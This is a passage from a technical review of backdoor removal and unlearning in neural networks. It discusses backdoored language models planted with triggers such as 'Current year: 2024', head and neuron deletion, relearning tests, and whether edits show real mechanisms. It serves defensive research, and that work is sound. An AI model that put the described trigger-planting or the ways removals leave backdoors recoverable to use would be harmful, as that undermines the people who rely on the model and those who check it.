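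| Edit to the largest CLIP model | Accuracy on the eight tasks | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector matched the task vector in size and, by chance, in side effects, so neither property can explain why only the task vector removed the skills. On GPT-2 Large, a random vector left both toxicity and perplexity unchanged.

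A random vector is still an easy control to beat. In a model with 100 million weights, its component along any given direction is typically about a ten-thousandth of its length, so it will almost never affect a specific skill. A harder control for TBAR would be to subtract a component computed from the wrong trigger, such as the warp component from a model with the patch backdoor. If that also removed the backdoor, the trigger component would be less specific than it seems. Abdelraheem and colleagues did mix clean images into the data used to compute the component, and the trade-off between backdoor removal and clean accuracy got worse as the share of clean images rose.

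Gradient ascent removed more of the eight skills than the task vector did, but it ruined the model. Ilharco and colleagues compared the methods without holding side effects equal. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) makes a better comparison by reporting the lowest target-task accuracy each method can reach while keeping at least 95% of performance on a control task.

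### Deleting attention heads from a language model

Researchers have tried deleting the parts of language models that respond to the trigger. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in two models with about 7 billion weights each. In one kind of backdoor, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model refuse every request in the same words.

To find the attention heads responsible, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, put that average into the model while it processed a clean prompt, and measured how much more likely the attacker's response became. They deleted the highest-scoring heads. In a second edit, they summed those heads' average outputs into a "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the activations at a single layer. Subtracting this vector at every token would be equivalent to changing a layer's constant offset,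 though the vector itself isn't a weight component.

Yu and colleagues report that deleting about 3% of the attention heads can reduce attack success by over 90%, and that subtracting the vector can bring it close to zero. Deletion was much less effective against the fixed refusal, where attack success was still about 70% after removing 32 of Llama-2's 1,024 heads.

An independent replication of the fixed-refusal experiment found that even this overstated the effect. It used 256 prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data, and a language model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. Removing 32 heads lowered attack success on Llama-2 to 65% when only the exact refusal counted as a success. But many of the other answers were refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When every refusal counted, attack success was about 99%.

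The backdoor vector did better, but by much less than the usual measure, attack success rate, suggested. On Llama-2 it cut the attack success rate by 95%, but the share of good answers recovered only to 30%, compared with an expected 66% without a trigger. Measured by good answers, the edit undid 46% of the backdoor's effect on Llama-2 and 28% on the other model, Qwen2.5. The best layer also depended on the measure. On Llama-2, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest attack success rate, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

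Deleting heads also harmed ordinary answers. On Qwen2.5, the damage began with the second head deleted, before the deletions had any real effect on the backdoor. One possible reason is that backdoors reuse parts the model needs for other things. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models with a trigger that makes them switch language. Of the heads that either process the trigger or normally control the output language, between 18% and 43% did both.

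### What a low attack success rate can hide

The attack success rate counts only the attacker's chosen output, so a backdoor can seem to be removed when the trigger now causes a different wrong output. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that gradient ascent can redirect a trigger to different classes without removing its effect. For example, a model that labelled a triggered picture of a cat "banana" might now label it "lemon". Abdelraheem and colleagues measure attack success and accuracy on clean images, but not how often the edited model classifies triggered images correctly, so their near-zero attack success rates don't rule out some shifting of this kind.

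A broken model can also have an attack success rate of 0%. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested PURE, a defence that deletes attention heads, on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Attack success fell to 0% for all four triggers, but accuracy was only 50.9%. The attack was meant to make the model output "negative", and 444 of the 872 test reviews were positive, so a model that labelled every review positive would get exactly these scores.

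The right target for attack success is a clean model's rate, which isn't zero because a clean model makes ordinary mistakes. In the same test, a clean model gave the attacker's label to between 2.2% and 16.5% of triggered reviews, depending on the trigger. Tong and colleagues' method came closer to these rates. It replaces selected weight matrices with those of a second model trained on a similar task, which amounts to subtracting the difference between the two. Attack success fell to between 1.9% and 10.4%, and accuracy fell from about 96% to about 92%. The method needs a suitable second model, but that model can have a backdoor too, as long as it's a different one.

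### Deleting a small share of the neurons

The most convincing deletion of a backdoor from a language model used a trained mask over neurons. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts any single output of a weight matrix as a neuron, which is a broader definition than the one used so far. The researchers trained the mask on 100 examples to switch off neurons so that the backdoor was removed and ordinary answers were preserved.

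Deleting 0.42% of these neurons from a Llama model with 8 billion weights cut the success rate of a refusal backdoor from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. Accuracy on a general exam fell only from 68.8% to 67.2%. Word overlap between the model's answers to triggered prompts and reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the 50.1% measured before the backdoor was planted, so the edited model was answering the prompts rather than refusing in different words.

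Deletion worked less well on a backdoor triggered by poetic style, where the attack still succeeded 15.2% of the time on one dataset and 30.1% on a second. A simpler way of training the mask reduced attack success on the refusal backdoor to zero, but the exam score fell to 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

Fine-tuning did about as well as deletion. Fine-tuning only the located neurons, about 1% of the weights, removed the backdoor roughly as well as LoRA or fine-tuning the whole model. A random 1% might have worked too, given the earlier results for a random tenth of the neurons. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* acknowledges that most recent defences use fine-tuning, largely because it performs better, but argues that deletion is more robust when data are scarce.

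Removing one direction from the activations takes even less compute, but it can fail badly. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested this on a small image classifier, using pairs of internal features from clean and triggered inputs to find the direction. The method worked mainly on the patch trigger. Attack success was still 68% for the warp trigger and 89% for the faint noise trigger. Subtracting weights nearly eliminated both of these attacks in CLIP, but CLIP is a different network and was tested on different images.

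### The untested case of parameter decomposition

A literature search found no experiment that used parameter decomposition to remove a backdoor. Bushnaq and colleagues don't say that any of the models they decomposed had a backdoor.

The four-layer model would again be a convenient place to start. An experimenter could plant a backdoor in it and run a targeted decomposition, with triggered prompts as the target data and ordinary text as the general data. The experimenter should then compare the resulting subcomponents with the trigger component, gradient ascent and the singular parts of the weight change that planted the backdoor. If the experimenter planted it with a rank-16 LoRA, as Yu and colleagues did, the weight change in each matrix would have at most 16 singular parts, few enough to delete one at a time.

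One could measure removal by the KL divergence between the edited model's output on a triggered prompt and the original model's output on the same prompt without the trigger. Both a reworded refusal and gibberish would then count as failures.

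## Is the skill gone after the edit, or only suppressed?

A drop in performance on the target task shows only that the model no longer displays the skill on the inputs tested. The network may contain a second mechanism that does the same job, it may still use the knowledge when a question is rephrased, or a little retraining may bring the skill back. Many edits that looked complete have failed when researchers rephrased the questions or retrained the model, but nobody seems to have tried retraining after deleting subcomponents found by parameter decomposition.

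### Hidden duplicates

The pressure to use few components can make a decomposition miss duplicate mechanisms. Suppose a model chooses among 16 tokens, and two mechanisms each add 10 to the score of the right one, while all other scores are 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Both mechanisms together give the right token a probability of almost 100%, and either one alone gives it 99.93%. Marking both as important would double the importance penalty but reduce the KL divergence by less than 0.001, so training tends to mark only one. In a targeted decomposition, the other ends up in the residual component, Δ.

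Deleting the marked mechanism from the full model lowers the probability only to 99.93%. Deleting it from a reduced circuit that contains only the active parts leaves all 16 tokens equally likely, a KL divergence of 2.77. The redundancy test of Vigouroux and Sharkey, described earlier, checks for this contrast. It flags a subcomponent if deleting it raises the average KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the circuit, where the average is over the inputs on which the subcomponent is active.

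In the toy transformer used to check the test, either of two attention layers can copy a number alone. Training never switched off the final matrix after these layers, so that matrix served as an example of a part without a duplicate. The test flagged many of the attention subcomponents, so the decomposition had left their duplicates in Δ.

On the language models, the test found no sign of duplicates for "np" and "pd" but some for CSS. The result for "np" and "pd" doesn't rule out partial backups, because the test detects a duplicate only when it compensates almost completely for the deletion. If a deletion noticeably damages the full model, the divergence there can't be compared with the divergence in the reduced circuit. For the "numpy" prompt, deletions often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit. The test is therefore of little use for the subcomponents whose deletion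 matters most.

For "np", the deletion experiment is better evidence. The completion disappeared even though Δ was still in place, and a duplicate in Δ that could complete the prompt alone would have preserved it. There is no such evidence for CSS, because Vigouroux and Sharkey reported only single deletions. Duplicates in Δ might preserve much of the skill even if someone deleted every CSS-specific subcomponent. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that such duplicates could undermine unlearning, which aims to erase every instance of a fact.

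### Other ways of asking

Unlearning can suppress the usual wording of an answer without removing the fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested this on a model that had unlearned facts about invented authors. One question asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The model had largely stopped producing the standard answer sentence. But when the prompt included that sentence up to the word "is", the model still gave the right names, with a leakage score of about 0.9.

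Suslik, Shafran and Geva compared two question formats on a larger scale in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026). They tried to remove 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and golf, from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. For each concept, they wrote 50 test questions, each in an open-ended and a four-option multiple-choice version.

The difference between formats was largest for PISCES, which reverses concept features in selected neurons. With settings tuned for open-ended questions, PISCES cut Llama's open-ended accuracy on eight of the concepts from 74.5% to 11.0%, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 76.0%. Since guessing gives 25% on multiple choice, the model kept 83% of its above-chance score, so it could still recognise most of the answers it no longer wrote.

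Tuning for multiple choice instead of open-ended questions helped lower multiple-choice accuracy, and open-ended accuracy stayed low. With CRISP, which trains a LoRA to suppress sparse-autoencoder features on text about the concept, Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 61.0% after tuning for open-ended questions. With RMU, it was about 25% either way.

A low open-ended score can also reflect general damage. When Suslik and colleagues tuned CRISP for multiple choice and tested all 18 concepts, Llama's open-ended accuracy on the concepts it was supposed to forget fell from 67.1% to 4.8%, but its accuracy on similar topics it was supposed to remember also fell, from 79.3% to 43.4%. Each question format therefore needs its own test questions on topics the model should remember.

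The format can even change how far a component edit beats a random one. Suslik and colleagues' own method, EMBER, subtracts weight components from the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token. It has three steps:

- It takes the rows for tokens that occur in 300 sentences about the concept or 300 neutral ones, and splits them into 100 or 200 features plus a remainder. Each feature is present in only about 1% of the tokens.
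- It keeps features that are, on average, more than twice as strong in tokens found only in the concept sentences as in tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checks that they fit the concept.
- It subtracts a multiple of those features from the rows of the concept's tokens.

As a baseline, the researchers added random noise to the same rows, tuning its strength in the same way. On Gemma, multiple-choice accuracy was 49.4% after subtraction and 62.2% after noise, a gap of 13 points. On open-ended questions the gap was only 5 points (25.3% after subtraction and 30.7% after noise), so testing those alone would have given much less reason to prefer subtracting the components to adding noise.

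### Retraining as a test

An edit can pass both formats and still be easy to undo. A relearning test fine-tunes the edited model briefly and measures how much of the skill returns. The fine-tuning text must not contain the test answers, or the model could learn them again.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* splits the unwanted facts into two groups that reveal as little as possible about each other. It applies unlearning to both groups, retrains the model on the first, which contains 80% of the facts, and tests it on the remaining 20%. On cybersecurity questions, the unlearning method RMU cut a Llama model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, but retraining raised it to 54.6%, restoring about 90% of the lost accuracy on facts that the retraining didn't cover.

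Retraining can also reverse the ranking of two methods. One unlearning method lowered accuracy on the same questions to 20.2%, and a variant lowered it to 25.9%, so the original looked better. After retraining, accuracy rose to 37.2% with the original and 31.6% with the variant. General ability was almost the same in both cases.

Suslik and colleagues retrained their models on paragraphs about each concept for two passes, after filtering out direct answers to the test questions. The table shows Llama's accuracy averaged over the 18 concepts. SNMF removes concept directions from feed-forward matrices.

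| Edit | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 84.4% | – |
| RMU | 4.2% | 22.8% | 70% |
| CRISP | 4.8% | 36.9% | 76% |
| RMU + EMBER | 8.1% | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 6.7% | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU seemed to remove the concepts completely, with multiple-choice accuracy slightly below guessing, but most of the knowledge was still easy to recover by retraining. Adding EMBER to RMU hardly changed the multiple-choice score before retraining but changed it by 23 points afterwards. SNMF and EMBER, the two edits based entirely on subtracting directions, regained only about 6 points together. This is encouraging for component edits, but the retraining was short, and a more thorough attempt might recover more.

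Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, examined what such edits leave in the weights. They trained two-layer networks to detect whether an input satisfies any of several clauses, such as "inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on". The networks are small enough that their weights show which neurons detect which clause. The researchers used three methods to make the networks forget one clause, choosing settings that stopped the networks detecting that clause but preserved detection of the others. They then counted how many passes through the retraining data a network needed before it again detected 80% of the examples.

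| How the network forgot the clause | Retrained on that clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector subtracted | 10 passes | 10 passes | 14 passes (17% of runs failed) |
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes | 9 passes | 37 passes (54% failed) |
| New network trained to imitate the old one on other clauses | 17 passes | Never within 60 | Never within 60 |

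Subtracting the task vector, a weight component of the kind used earlier against backdoors, barely changed the direction of the weights used to detect the clause. The cosine distance between the old and new weights (0 means the same direction, 1 means perpendicular) was 0.004 in neurons that detect clauses and 0.017 in neurons that prevent false alarms. Retraining on unrelated clauses was often enough to restore detection, and nearly all of the weight change during recovery lay along the line of the original edit. Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining tends to reverse the edit, and that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

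The imitating network had very different weights, with cosine distances of about 1, and came closest of the three to real removal. But it failed to learn the clause even from data that included it, possibly because another clause was hard to fit into its new weights. Slow relearning can therefore mean that the old knowledge is gone, but it can also mean that the network has become bad at learning something new.

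Matching the behaviour of a model that never had the knowledge doesn't show that the skill is gone either. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared methods at equal levels of forgetting on a benchmark of invented authors. Methods that restore earlier behaviour, including task-vector subtraction, produced models with a KL divergence of about 0.1 from a model retrained without the unwanted facts, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO. Subtraction was clearly better by this measure, but in Kodama and colleagues' networks it could stop a behaviour completely and still leave the weights almost ready to produce it again.

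### Reversed components

Flipping a component's sign can suppress a skill very effectively, but it leaves the component in place. In the German experiment, Bushnaq got the best results when the trained scale became negative. With a scale of −3, for example, the subcomponent uvᵀ becomes −3uvᵀ, which still responds to the same pattern v but produces an output three times as strong in the opposite direction. A later layer could use that signal by reversing its own response, and anyone with the decomposition could undo the edit by changing one number.

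Setting the scale to 0 would remove the signal that this subcomponent passes on, and with it one use of the information that a text is German. The earlier layers would still produce the pattern v, so the information itself could remain in the activations.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows in a small network how a signal can survive when it no longer appears in the output. The network uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a unit scores 3 when a feature is present and 1 when it is absent. Subtracting 5 gives −2 and −4, so the output is 0 in both cases, but the scores before the ReLU still differ. In the study, restoring one such constant partly exposed the hidden signal. *Hidden not Deleted* therefore recommends measuring an output's size separately from how well it distinguishes inputs, but cautions that language models may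 behave differently.

However, reversing a feature isn't necessarily easier to undo than other edits. Subtracting a feature once with EMBER deletes it exactly, and subtracting a larger multiple leaves a reversed copy. Suslik and colleagues tried multiples up to 200. Forgetting improved rapidly up to about 50, and subtracting 50 times a feature leaves −49 times the original. Adding EMBER still made models more resistant to retraining, and PISCES, which also reverses features, had resisted retraining better than RMU in the earlier experiment on Llama. Suslik and colleagues retrained only the model with the best settings for each concept, so their results don't show whether exact deletion of the same features would have resisted retraining better or worse.

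### Adding these tests to a comparison

A comparison of removal methods should first match the edited models on side effects, then give them all the same further tests, whether the edit deleted subcomponents, deleted neurons or trained a LoRA. The German experiment would be a good place to start. Bushnaq tested German only on parliamentary proceedings, so the first tests to add would use German dialogue, news and texts that switch into German halfway.

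The experimenter would then retrain each edited model on the same few German passages and measure its loss on other German text after every step. Any model improves at German when it trains on German, so the experimenter would also need a comparison model that had never learned it. The four-layer model is small enough to train again from scratch with German filtered out. If an edited model relearned German much faster than this comparison model learned it, the edit had left something useful behind. Teaching all the models a language that none of them knew would show whether an edit had made learning harder in general. For the single subcomponent, the experimenter should test a scale of 0 as well as the trained negative scale.

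No published study of deleting weight components seems to include all of these checks. Suslik and colleagues come closest. They used two question formats, retraining and a random baseline, but they had no reference model trained without the concept, and they got their components by splitting the embedding table. There is much less evidence on subcomponents found by parameter decomposition. The experiment on GPT-2-small included a reversed question, and the edited model still answered it with "Tiger Woods". Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for duplicates, but neither they nor Bushnaq reports any retraining.

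## Does a successful removal show that a component is a real mechanism?

A clean removal is evidence that the deleted component was a mechanism, but the evidence is weaker the more often other parts would have passed the same test. If a component carries out one piece of the network's computation, deleting it should remove that piece and little else. But a skill can also disappear because an edit breaks something the skill depends on, or overrides the skill from another part of the network.

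In its summary of the emoticon experiment, Goodfire argues that such precise edits demonstrate that parameter decomposition "identifies real computational machinery within models". Experiments with other kinds of edit suggest that a precise edit is not enough to show this, although some edits to subcomponents are stronger evidence than a plain deletion.

### How much a success should change one's mind

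Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after the edit = odds before the edit × P(success if mechanism) ÷ P(success if not)

A successful removal is stronger evidence that a component is a real mechanism when deleting other parts rarely works. Suppose someone thinks a component has a 50% chance of being a real mechanism, and that deleting a real mechanism removes the skill cleanly 80% of the time. If deleting other parts works 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 40 (80% divided by 2%), and a success raises the probability from 50% to 98%. If deleting other parts works 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.3, and a success raises the probability to 57%.

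Removal can fail even when the component is a real mechanism. The network may have a backup that preserves the skill, or the mechanism may also serve other tasks, so that deleting it affects those tasks too. A failed removal therefore does not prove that a component is meaningless.

The chance that removal succeeds on a part that isn't a mechanism depends on what kind of part it is. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a model on only two prompts, every resulting subcomponent had heavy side effects. Their clean deletion of "np" is therefore strong evidence against the idea that any trained rank-one part would work as well. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that neurons or singular vectors would, because nobody tried them. In the 7B model, curvature and singular vectors nearly tied, so such alternatives can succeed about as often as the favoured method.

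Removing the skill is stronger evidence that a component is a real mechanism than sparing everything else is. Training already pushes towards few side effects wherever a subcomponent is inactive, so finding few side effects has a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

Even a large ratio may show only that a component is necessary for a skill, not that the model stores the skill there. Two of the subcomponents that Vigouroux and Sharkey edited copy information from the second-to-last token to the last one. Deleting the one for "numpy" could stop the model from writing "np" even if a different layer stores the association between the two. A component may also do more than its name suggests. For example, changing the "German" subcomponent damaged Italian.

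### Edits that work in the wrong place

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* drew attention to this problem in 2023. It used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts the model knew. To locate each fact, the researchers used causal tracing, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measuring how much of the right answer's probability came back.

They also edited each fact with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME did not work best where tracing located a fact, although it should have if tracing finds where the model stores the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for the facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this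 only to 94.8%.

ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, so there may have been little left for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, many of which left far more variation unexplained, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points of it. The goal closest to removing a skill was erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer.

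The paper's suggested explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A transformer builds up information over many layers, so a change at one layer can override what the others contribute. The paper argues that where a model carries a fact and where best to change it are separate questions, so an edit may not test a localisation claim at all. It doesn't conclude that tracing is wrong.

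*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for one kind of edit. The edit was meant to make a 7-billion-weight model answer questions truthfully when many people would repeat a misconception. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

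The first edit added a fixed vector to each head's output, pointing from the head's average activation on false answers towards its average on true ones. Editing the 16 chosen heads worked far better than editing 16 random heads, across 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most researchers would have counted that as good evidence that the model represents truthfulness in those heads.

The chosen heads' advantage largely vanished when the researchers trained the added vector and let its strength vary with the input. Random sets of 16 heads then often did as well as the chosen set, and both came close to fine-tuning every layer. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the researchers used the same activations to select them and to build the edit. In a head with a poor classifier, the fixed vector was probably mostly noise.

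In the single-head experiment described earlier, five of 24 random heads (about 21%) worked as well as the best edit. If heads with no special role succeed at that rate, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 4.8, even if editing the right head always works. With only 24 heads, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%, which puts the limit between 14 and 2.4. If exactly one of the 1,024 heads were responsible for truthfulness, a ratio of 4.8 means a successful edit would raise the probability that the edited head is the right one from 0.1% to at most about 0.5%.

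The ratio is probably higher for plain deletion, since most of the random deletions described earlier had little effect. But selection and testing overlap for deletion too, because Vigouroux and Sharkey chose the "np" subcomponents from 248 candidates by deletion on two prompts and tested them by deletion on the same prompts. Running the same search over 248 neurons or singular parts would give a fair estimate of how often other parts succeed.

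### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a fact, so researchers can't usually check a proposed location directly. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location before training. They trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

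Three groups supplied the target data and three supplied the retained data. After applying an unlearning method, Boglioni and colleagues calculated a localisation score, which is the probability that a random weight from the target groups' share of the weights shows stronger signs of unlearning than a random weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tried several measures of unlearning, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed what the weight had learned, and used the best result for each method.

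They tested SimNPO (a variant of NPO), as well as AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first decide where to edit. They also ran an "oracle", which applies gradient difference to only the correct weights. The table shows the results for email addresses in the larger model.

| Method | Target tokens still correct | Probability of correct answer on retained data | Change in general exam score | Localisation score |
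|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 1.5% | +0.2 points | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 0.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 99.9% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

SimNPO removed most of the email addresses and preserved the details it was meant to keep, but its changes were almost unrelated to where the model had stored the addresses. The two methods designed to find that location did no better than chance. A researcher who looked only at the target data could easily have concluded that MemFlex had found the stored addresses.

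The oracle had the best results overall, which suggests that knowing the location helps. It was also the most resistant to retraining. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details, then asked for each forgotten address 200 times, and the oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. But it did no better than SimNPO with phone and driver's licence numbers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the oracle and SimNPO also use different training objectives. It lacks a control that applies gradient difference to the same number of randomly chosen weights. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control with other planted facts and detected no advantage for the true location.

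The assigned weights are also only part of the mechanism for recalling an address. They are the ones that changed when the model learned the address, but recalling it also requires weights that process the question and the person's name. And since the assigned weights are scattered at random, no small set of rank-one parts could match them. In early tests, though, the models memorised the data about equally well when each group was assigned whole neurons and attention heads. An experimenter could use a model trained this way to test parameter decomposition directly, by decomposing the model, finding the subcomponents that matter for one group's addresses, and checking how much of their weight lies in that group's neurons and heads.

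### Where to store and where to edit

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best place to remove a fact is where the model stores it. They planted invented facts in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model through either its own weights or a LoRA. A localisation score identified the route with an accuracy of 0.98, on the same scale as the *LACUNA* score. They then used NPO to remove each of 36 facts through each route, training about 6 million weights each time.

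Editing through the LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. The better route for removal matched the storage route only 17 times, which is no better than chance. One would expect about that many matches if half of the facts were stored each way and one editing tool nearly always worked better. The result therefore shows that the choice of tool mattered far more than the place, and it isn't evidence that localisation identified the wrong place. Qian and colleagues also reject the conclusion that localisation is uninformative, and argue only that it isn't enough for deciding where to edit.

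Their tests on the larger *LACUNA* model support this distinction more directly. They compared ten ways of choosing which columns of the feed-forward matrices to train. One method ranked first when they trained the columns with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. The stored data were the same in both cases, so the best place to edit can't simply be where the model stores the data.

The success of random choices also varied. Random columns ranked ninth and last in those two tests, but third both times on a set of questions about invented authors. The chance that an edit elsewhere succeeds thus depends on the task and the method of editing. Researchers can't measure it once and reuse the result, so each claim about a mechanism needs its own control.

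### Swapping "np" and "pd"

One reply to these objections is to use a stricter test than removal, such as making the model write "pd" after "import numpy as" and "np" after "import pandas as" while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Almost any serious damage can stop a model from writing "np", but far fewer changes could produce this swap.

Vigouroux and Sharkey produced this result in the twelve-layer model by exchanging the write directions of paired subcomponents. Suppose that u₁v₁ᵀ is specific to the "numpy" prompt and u₂v₂ᵀ to the "pandas" prompt, and that both belong to the matrix W. With a scale c, one can write the exchange as

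W′ = W − u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ + c u₂v₁ᵀ + (1/c) u₁v₂ᵀ

The scale c compensates for differences in how strongly the two parts respond. If v₁·x is 2 on the "numpy" prompt and v₂·x is 3 on the "pandas" prompt, then c is 1.5. The "numpy" prompt now produces 1.5 × 2 = 3 units of u₂, the amount that the "pandas" prompt used to produce. The "pandas" prompt now produces 2 units of u₁.

They swapped one pair in an attention layer and one in a feed-forward layer of the same block. The edited model gave the swapped completions, including when the import lines appeared in ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the KL divergence from the original model was below 0.1. That included places where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons, so the edit hadn't exchanged the two tokens everywhere.

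Training the decomposition involves removing parts or scaling them down, but never joining a read direction to a different write direction, so it helps less with the swap than with deletion. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore call the swap a stricter test of whether the subcomponents reflect the model's own computation. They chose both pairs in advance and tried no others, so they didn't pick two successes out of many attempts.

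The result still doesn't distinguish parameter decomposition from other methods. ROME can make a model give a false answer with a rank-one change at almost any layer, so changing an answer doesn't require finding the original mechanism. However, ROME has to optimise for the new answer, whereas the swap reuses directions that the decomposition had already found. Swapping directions taken from the model's average activations on the two prompts, or from singular vectors, would be a closer comparison, but nobody has reported trying either.

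Two pairs are also too few to estimate a success rate. Python has many conventional abbreviations, such as "plt" for "matplotlib.pyplot" and "sns" for "seaborn", so an experimenter could try dozens of swaps and predict each result beforehand. If 40 of 50 swaps worked with subcomponents and only two of 50 worked with singular vectors, the likelihood ratio favoring subcomponents would be about 20. If 35 of the singular-vector swaps also worked, the ratio would be close to 1, even if each subcomponent swap looked impressive.

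### Rewriting the emoticon subcomponent

The emoticon edit on the four-layer model also goes beyond what training tested, but it tests only half of a subcomponent, because Bushnaq and colleagues kept the read direction, v, and replaced the write direction. The edit's success is good evidence that v·x distinguishes the start of an emoticon from an ordinary colon, but it is no evidence about what the subcomponent originally did with that information. A classifier trained on labelled emoticons could also provide a direction that makes this distinction, and splicing that direction into the weights might work equally well, even though the classifier is not one of the model's mechanisms.

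The decomposition found the direction without labels and before anyone had thought of editing emoticons, which counts in its favour. But Bushnaq and colleagues cherry-picked the task. They call the experiment "very preliminary" and claim only that the method shows some promise for editing, a more cautious conclusion than Goodfire's.

### Agreement between decompositions

Researchers can also test components without editing the model, by checking whether separate decompositions find the same ones. Bushnaq and colleagues give a hypothetical example of why this might matter. Suppose someone builds a separate component for each training text to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, then adds one leftover component so that they all sum to the original weights. Only one component is active on each text and the outputs match the model's exactly, but the components are a lookup table and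 don't explain how the model works.

Adversarial ablation should rule out this example, because the invented components would interfere with one another when the program switches idle ones back on. Comparing runs with different random starting values is a further safeguard, since there is no particular reason to expect arbitrary components to match across runs.

Full decompositions of the four-layer model from separate runs agree only moderately. After matching subcomponents between runs, Bushnaq and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.13 for untrained ones. The figure given earlier for whole subcomponents, 0.28, is lower than either because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions.

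Targeted decompositions seem to agree more across runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model twice for the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts, and the read directions were very similar in both runs. The write directions matched less well in the query and key matrices of the attention layers. Rotation can explain some of that difference. An attention score depends on the product q·k of a query and a key, which stays the same when both are rotated in the same way, so two runs can find write directions that look different but give the same attention.

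A separate check is to vary the target data. Of the 77 subcomponents for both prompts, 69 also appeared in a decomposition for one prompt alone. This is some evidence that training doesn't simply build whatever parts suit the examples, because then adding a second prompt could have changed all of them. But all three decompositions used the same method on the same model, so they could share the same errors. The agreement also doesn't extend to the full decomposition, which uses far more subcomponents for the same two prompts.

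Agreement between runs can't show by itself that a component is a real mechanism. It rules out chance as the source of the component, but a bias built into the method could produce the same wrong result each time. Singular vectors come out the same every time because calculating them involves no randomness. Transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate feed-forward layers, reached an average similarity of 0.81 between runs in one version, well above that of the subcomponents.

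Disagreement between decompositions isn't decisive either. It can result from rotations or incomplete training, or from the fact that a mechanism that needs several dimensions can be split into rank-one parts in many equally good ways. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and suggest that there may be a range of equally faithful ones. In that case, it would make little sense to ask whether one subcomponent is the real mechanism, but one could still ask whether a set of subcomponents correctly predicts the effects of new edits.

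The evidence also comes from different decompositions. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked agreement on the four-layer model, but deleted and swapped the "np" and "pd" subcomponents in the twelve-layer one. The evidence would be more convincing if the same subcomponents reappeared with new random starting values and passed the deletion and swap tests each time.

### Losing to a baseline

If deleting a subcomponent works less well than fine-tuning, that is only weak evidence that the subcomponent isn't a real mechanism. A LoRA can make any edit that deletion can, and many others, so with enough examples and good tuning it should do at least as well even if the subcomponent is exactly the mechanism its discoverers say it is. It should also win if the subcomponent is meaningless, so the result is almost equally likely either way. The emoticon edit did worse than LoRAs trained on 947 examples, which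 is a reason to prefer the LoRAs as a tool but hardly a reason to doubt the subcomponent.

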